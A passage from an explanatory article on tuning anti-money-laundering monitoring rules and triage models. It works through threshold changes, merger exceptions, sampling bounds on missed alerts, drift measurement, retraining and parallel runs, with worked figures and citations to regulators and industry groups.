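| Ordinary business | 90 | Different thresholds for different kinds of customer |
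| Data error | 20 | Correct the records |
| Unexplained, not reported | 20 | None until someone knows more |
| Reported | 10 | None |

A manager who saw only "190 false positives" would probably raise the threshold. That would not correct the faulty records, which other rules may also use.

If 50 of the 90 ordinary alerts came from wholesalers that pay their suppliers as soon as their customers pay them, the bank could give wholesalers a threshold of €250,000 and leave dentists at €100,000. Grouping customers this way depends on good customer records. SAS's *3 techniques to improve AML transaction monitoring strategies*, a software vendor's article, warns that outdated records can distort the groups. A launderer can also register a company as a wholesaler, so the bank should check that the company really trades in goods.

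MemberCheck, another vendor, calls a rule a strong candidate for adjustment or retirement if fewer than one in 100 of its alerts leads to a report. This is a reasonable prompt for review, but many rules raise too few alerts to apply it. A rule with 100 alerts and no reports could easily have a true reporting rate of 3%. The type of crime matters too. The Wolfsberg Group points out in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* that a model can have low productivity and still manage financial crime well. A rule that finds one terrorist financier in 500 alerts is probably worth keeping.

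### A merger exception or a higher threshold

Sorting the same 200 alerts by amount shows why a higher threshold is a poor way to deal with mergers.

| Amount received | Alerts | Verified corporate events | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 to €250,000 | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| €250,000 to €1 million | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Over €1 million | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 10 |

Raising the threshold to €250,000 for all companies would remove 100 alerts, but only ten of them concern corporate events, and the bank would lose six of its ten reports. At €1 million, the bank would lose nine reports and still have half the corporate-event alerts. Deals tend to involve large sums, so raising the threshold removes the alerts about them last.

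A narrow exception would remove up to 60 alerts and none of the ten reports. It would work like the packaging company's expected-activity note, which covers only named payments until a set date. In practice it would remove fewer alerts, because it would apply only to events the bank had verified before the payments arrived. If the bank had verified only 20 of the 60 events by then, analysts would still have to check the other 40 alerts.

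The EU authority AMLA published the final version of its monitoring guidelines on 2 December 2026. In *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, Abbott Pugh (2026) reports that AMLA expects firms to use company registers to detect changes of ownership. AMLA does not prescribe particular registers. When a firm has to verify information, it cannot rely on the customer's statement alone. Abbott Pugh, writing for the open-source ownership tool OpenCheck, argues that the evidence should show who holds what interest in whom, over what period, and according to which source. A bank could store the same details with each exception so that later reviewers can see why it applied.

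### Replaying the change on past data

Before changing the live rule, the bank runs the new version on past transactions. In the process the consultancy Protiviti describes, the bank adjusts the threshold in a separate tuning environment and generates alerts there, which reviewers then compare with red flags and past SARs.

A higher threshold is easy to replay because analysts have already reviewed every alert it would remove. A lower threshold produces new alerts, so analysts have to review some of them before the bank knows whether they are useful. In both cases, the bank should replay a different period from the one it used to choose the threshold, because a threshold chosen to suit last year's 200 alerts will look good on those alerts partly by coincidence. When replaying an exception, the bank should also use only events it had verified by the date of each payment.

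Rules overlap, so the results are harder to interpret. The software company Oracle criticises traditional testing for tuning each rule independently. Suppose a rule about payments to new countries would also have flagged the transactions behind four of the six reports lost at €250,000. The bank then appears to lose only two reports. But if another team relaxes the new-country rule in the same month, relying on the first rule to catch those transactions, the bank loses all six. It should replay the two changes together.

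### Sampling on both sides of the line

Past alerts contain little information about activity below the current threshold, so the bank needs below-the-line sampling, in which analysts review activity that did not raise an alert. In above-the-line sampling, they review activity that did. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* notes that rules cannot adapt their own thresholds, so people still have to review them regularly.

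Suppose analysts review 100 cases in which a company received between €80,000 and €100,000 and quickly paid most of it out. If five deserve a report, that rate is close to the 6% in the lowest band above the threshold. The threshold is then separating similar customers, and the bank should consider lowering it. If none deserves a report, the present threshold looks more reasonable, although 100 cases are too few to be certain.

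### What a clean sample proves

The same test applies to alerts that a triage model closes automatically. In the earlier example, the model closed 8,072 alerts in a month. Suppose analysts review a random 300 of them and find nothing suspicious.

If a share *p* of the closed alerts is suspicious, the chance of drawing 300 innocent ones is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

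When a sample contains no suspicious alerts, the 95% upper bound on their rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. Here the bound is about 1%, so the bank could have missed about 80 suspicious alerts among the 8,072 and still have drawn a sample with none.

In that example, the model had closed 80 suspicious alerts, a tenth of the 800 the rules had found. The bank would still get a clean sample about one month in 20, and a manager might then tell the board that the model misses nothing.

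| Closed alerts reviewed, none suspicious | Upper bound | Suspicious alerts that could remain | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 240 | 50 hours |
| 300 | 1% | about 80 | 150 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 24 | 500 hours |

Finding a few suspicious alerts still leaves the estimate imprecise. If three in 300 are suspicious, the best estimate is again about 80 missed alerts, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 230.

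Combining a year of clean monthly samples, 3,600 alerts in all, would lower the bound to about seven missed alerts a month. This works only if the model and the customers stay much the same, and a bank that changes its cut-off partway through the year has to start counting again.

A sample can also be large enough overall but far too small for one type of crime. If 200 of the 8,072 closed alerts concern trade finance, a random sample of 300 will include about seven of them. Even if all seven are clean, a third of the trade finance alerts could still be suspicious. The bank can review more trade finance alerts, and more of those just below the cut-off, as long as it weights the results by each group's true share of alerts when it estimates the total.

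### Estimating what never raised an alert

Random sampling works much less well on activity that no detector flagged. In the earlier example there were 989,210 such customer-months, 200 of them suspicious. A random sample of 300 would include none of the suspicious ones about 94% of the time. In that case, the upper bound of 1% would still allow for some 9,800 missed cases, nearly ten times as many suspicious customer-months as the bank has in total.

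The Dutch Banking Association therefore suggests sampling just below the threshold, where missed cases are more common, and extrapolating from there. It acknowledges that this involves statistical assumptions and that the method needs more work. The estimate can depend heavily on those assumptions. Suppose sampling suggests 50 suspicious customer-months among the 10,000 just below the threshold and 40 among the next 40,000. If the rate in the remaining 939,210 is 0.01%, they contain 94 more, and the detector's recall is about 81%. If the rate is 0.03%, they contain 282, and recall is 68%. No affordable sample could distinguish between those two rates.

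### Quick reviews and full investigations

These bounds assume that the reviewer recognises every suspicious case. Staff often review samples quickly, without contacting the customer. If such a review finds only half of the suspicious cases, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with 2% of the closed alerts being suspicious, or about 160 missed alerts.

Quick reviews can also make a threshold look better than it is. If analysts fully investigate transactions above the threshold but only glance at those below it, they will find less suspicious activity below it even if the two groups are identical. Quick reviews can mislead in the other direction too, because an analyst may mark a payment as suspicious when the customer could have explained it in one email.

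A bank can measure the difference by fully investigating a random subset of the sampled alerts, say 60 of the 300. It can also mix the sampled cases into the normal queue without marking them, because an analyst who knows a model has already dismissed an alert will probably expect to find nothing.

### Approving and releasing the change

Someone who didn't design the change should approve it, using a record that includes the reason for the change, the replay, the samples and every past report the change would have lost. *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships*, an article on the legal blog PayTechLaw, raises the question of whether firms can explain and document their thresholds. A long queue is not an adequate explanation on its own.

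According to CMS, AMLA's June draft would have required a documented transition and validation framework for any material change to a bank's monitoring logic. Banks should check the final wording. ABA (2021), the US bankers' association, asked regulators for examples of material changes because its members found it hard to tell which changes qualified. A bank could reasonably treat a change as material if it would have prevented any past report or if it exempts a whole group of customers.

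US regulators are less specific about testing than they used to be. Larson's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* quotes a 2021 statement that called it prudent to test filtering criteria and thresholds periodically and to have the system validated independently. The guidance that replaced it, summarised in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), does not cover fixed rules, so a bank need not put a new threshold through a full model validation. The bank must still detect and report suspicious activity, which is hard to do with untested thresholds.

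Banks can also check a model too much. The Wolfsberg Group complains that several teams review the same model from similar angles, so a model for a new risk takes months instead of weeks to release. It suggests validating a core model once and then testing only what differs in each new country or business line. This is sensible if the bank examines the differences closely. Community Federal's thresholds did not suit its fast-growing payments business, and testing only the software would not have revealed that.

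After release, the bank compares the number of alerts with the number in the replay. If the merger exception is expected to leave 180 of the 200 alerts a year, the rule should raise about 15 a month. If it raises two in the first month, the exception is probably too wide or some data have stopped arriving. The bank should keep the old settings ready so it can restore them the same day.

### Measuring drift

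Rules and models can also become less accurate when nobody changes them. The Population Stability Index, which can reveal the disruption after a bank's migration, also works for routine checks. The expected shares usually come from the training data, and each range of values adds (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected) to the index. Here is an example for companies' monthly receipts:

| Monthly receipts | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
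|---|---|---|---|
| Under €50,000 | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| €50,000 to €500,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over €500,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |

A falling share adds to the index just as a rising one does, because the difference and the logarithm are both negative and their product is positive. The result of 0.24 is just under the common warning level of 0.25, but it depends on how the ranges are drawn. If the developers had combined the top two ranges, the same change would have given 0.17. They should therefore fix the ranges in advance and not treat 0.24 as safe and 0.26 as alarming.

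One customer's merger barely moves the index. In a bank with 2,000 business customers, a company that jumps from the lowest range to the highest changes two of the shares by 0.05 percentage points, and the index rises to about 0.000002. The index should stay low, because the other 1,999 customers have not changed. The company needs a new baseline, but the model can stay as it is.

A merger of the bank itself, by contrast, can raise the index without any customer changing their behavior. Suppose the bank merges with another of the same size that serves larger companies, with 10% of customers in the lowest range, 30% in the middle and 60% in the highest. The combined shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, as in the table, and the index reaches 0.24.

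The index also barely changes when criminals change their behaviour, because there are so few of them. If all 1,000 suspicious customer-months in a million moved from the lowest range to the highest, the index would be about 0.000007. The Dutch Banking Association therefore separates data drift, a change in the inputs, from model drift, a loss of accuracy. New criminal methods can cause model drift without visible data drift.

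The bank can detect a loss of accuracy by tracking precision, which it gets from analysts' normal work, but it again has to allow for chance. With 2,718 alerts a month and a precision of 26.5%, chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than 1.7 percentage points, so a fall to 22% needs an explanation. With only 100 alerts, chance could move it by about nine points, and the same fall may be due to chance. Precision also falls if analysts become more reluctant to escalate, which a blind second review can reveal. It doesn't measure missed crime, so the bank has to keep sampling below the alert threshold.

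### Refresh, retraining and redevelopment

The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes three ways of updating a model. In a scheduled refresh, developers retrain it on recent data at a fixed interval. In triggered retraining, they retrain it because accuracy has fallen or the data have drifted past a limit set in advance. Redevelopment changes the design, for example by adding inputs or replacing the method. It is necessary when retraining fails to restore performance, or when new laws or technology require a different model.

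Developers should investigate a drift warning before retraining the model. If a migration has recorded every opening balance as an incoming payment, they should correct the records first, because retraining on them would teach the model that such inflows are normal. Even with clean data, retraining immediately after a bank merger may achieve little, because analysts have not yet investigated many of the new customers' alerts.

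Repeated retraining can also hide a design fault that new examples can't fix, such as a triage model that has no event field. Adding the field means redeveloping the model, and the bank then has to test how people fill in the field as well as how the model scores.

### Running the old and new systems side by side

In a parallel run, the old and new systems monitor the same live transactions for a time. Legal commentary on Mondaq about a 2018 statement by US regulators advised banks to test new processes alongside existing controls until the bank and its regulators were satisfied. The statement seems less demanding than that. According to the National Law Review, the regulators cautioned banks to judge whether and when a new approach was developed enough to replace the old one.

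Banks have since argued that parallel runs are often unnecessary. The Wolfsberg Group calls them an artefact of less advanced testing environments and prefers to test a new model on historical data. The Dutch Banking Association says a parallel run is "not a default requirement" if the bank can show that the new model is better. Both groups represent banks, which have an interest in avoiding parallel runs because they have to pay for two systems and two sets of alerts. But a long transition can also weaken monitoring. TD Bank added no new rules to its old system for four years after deciding to replace it.

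The best argument for a parallel run is that it uses the live feed, while a replay uses prepared data. A live feed may omit a branch or a type of customer, as Danske's filters did, and a test on a complete historical file would not show the omission. Historical tests also show little about how analysts cope with the new alerts.

A parallel run can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both systems miss. Suppose that in one month the old system's alerts lead to 40 reports and the new system's to 52, with 30 in common. Together they find 62 cases. If the two systems miss cases independently, the total is about 40 × 52 / 30, or 69, so both missed about seven. The true number missed is probably higher, because a model trained on the old system's results will tend to miss the same cases.

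A replay and some sampling should be enough to test a new threshold on a single rule. A short parallel run seems worth the money for a whole new system, mainly to check the data. The Dutch Banking Association advises everyone involved to agree on the evidence and criteria beforehand, which also makes it harder to extend the run indefinitely. CMS's summary of the AMLA draft mentions a documented transition but no parallel run. If only the trial system finds a suspicious payment, the bank still has to investigate it like any other.

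### Reports that the new system misses

In this example, the new system finds 22 cases that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one found, so it meets the Dutch banks' standard of a net improvement. The Wolfsberg Group also accepts that a new system may miss some cases the old one found. It says imprecise old rules led banks to file low-quality reports, and that a system with more data may find an innocent explanation for activity that once looked suspicious. It adds that an imperfect model may still be worth running if it detects crime the bank would otherwise miss.

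The objection is that totals can hide what the bank has lost. If the ten missed reports include the month's only three on trade-based laundering, 22 extra reports about cash deposits do not make up for them. The Dutch Banking Association therefore wants banks to show improvement for individual risks as well as overall. The Wolfsberg Group wants a bank that already rates its reports to examine the quality of the missed ones, and a bank that is relying on other controls to confirm that those controls would catch the activity.

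A bank that has just paid for a new system has an obvious reason to decide that the missed reports were poor. It could guard against this by having experienced investigators rate all 62 reports before they learn which system found each one.
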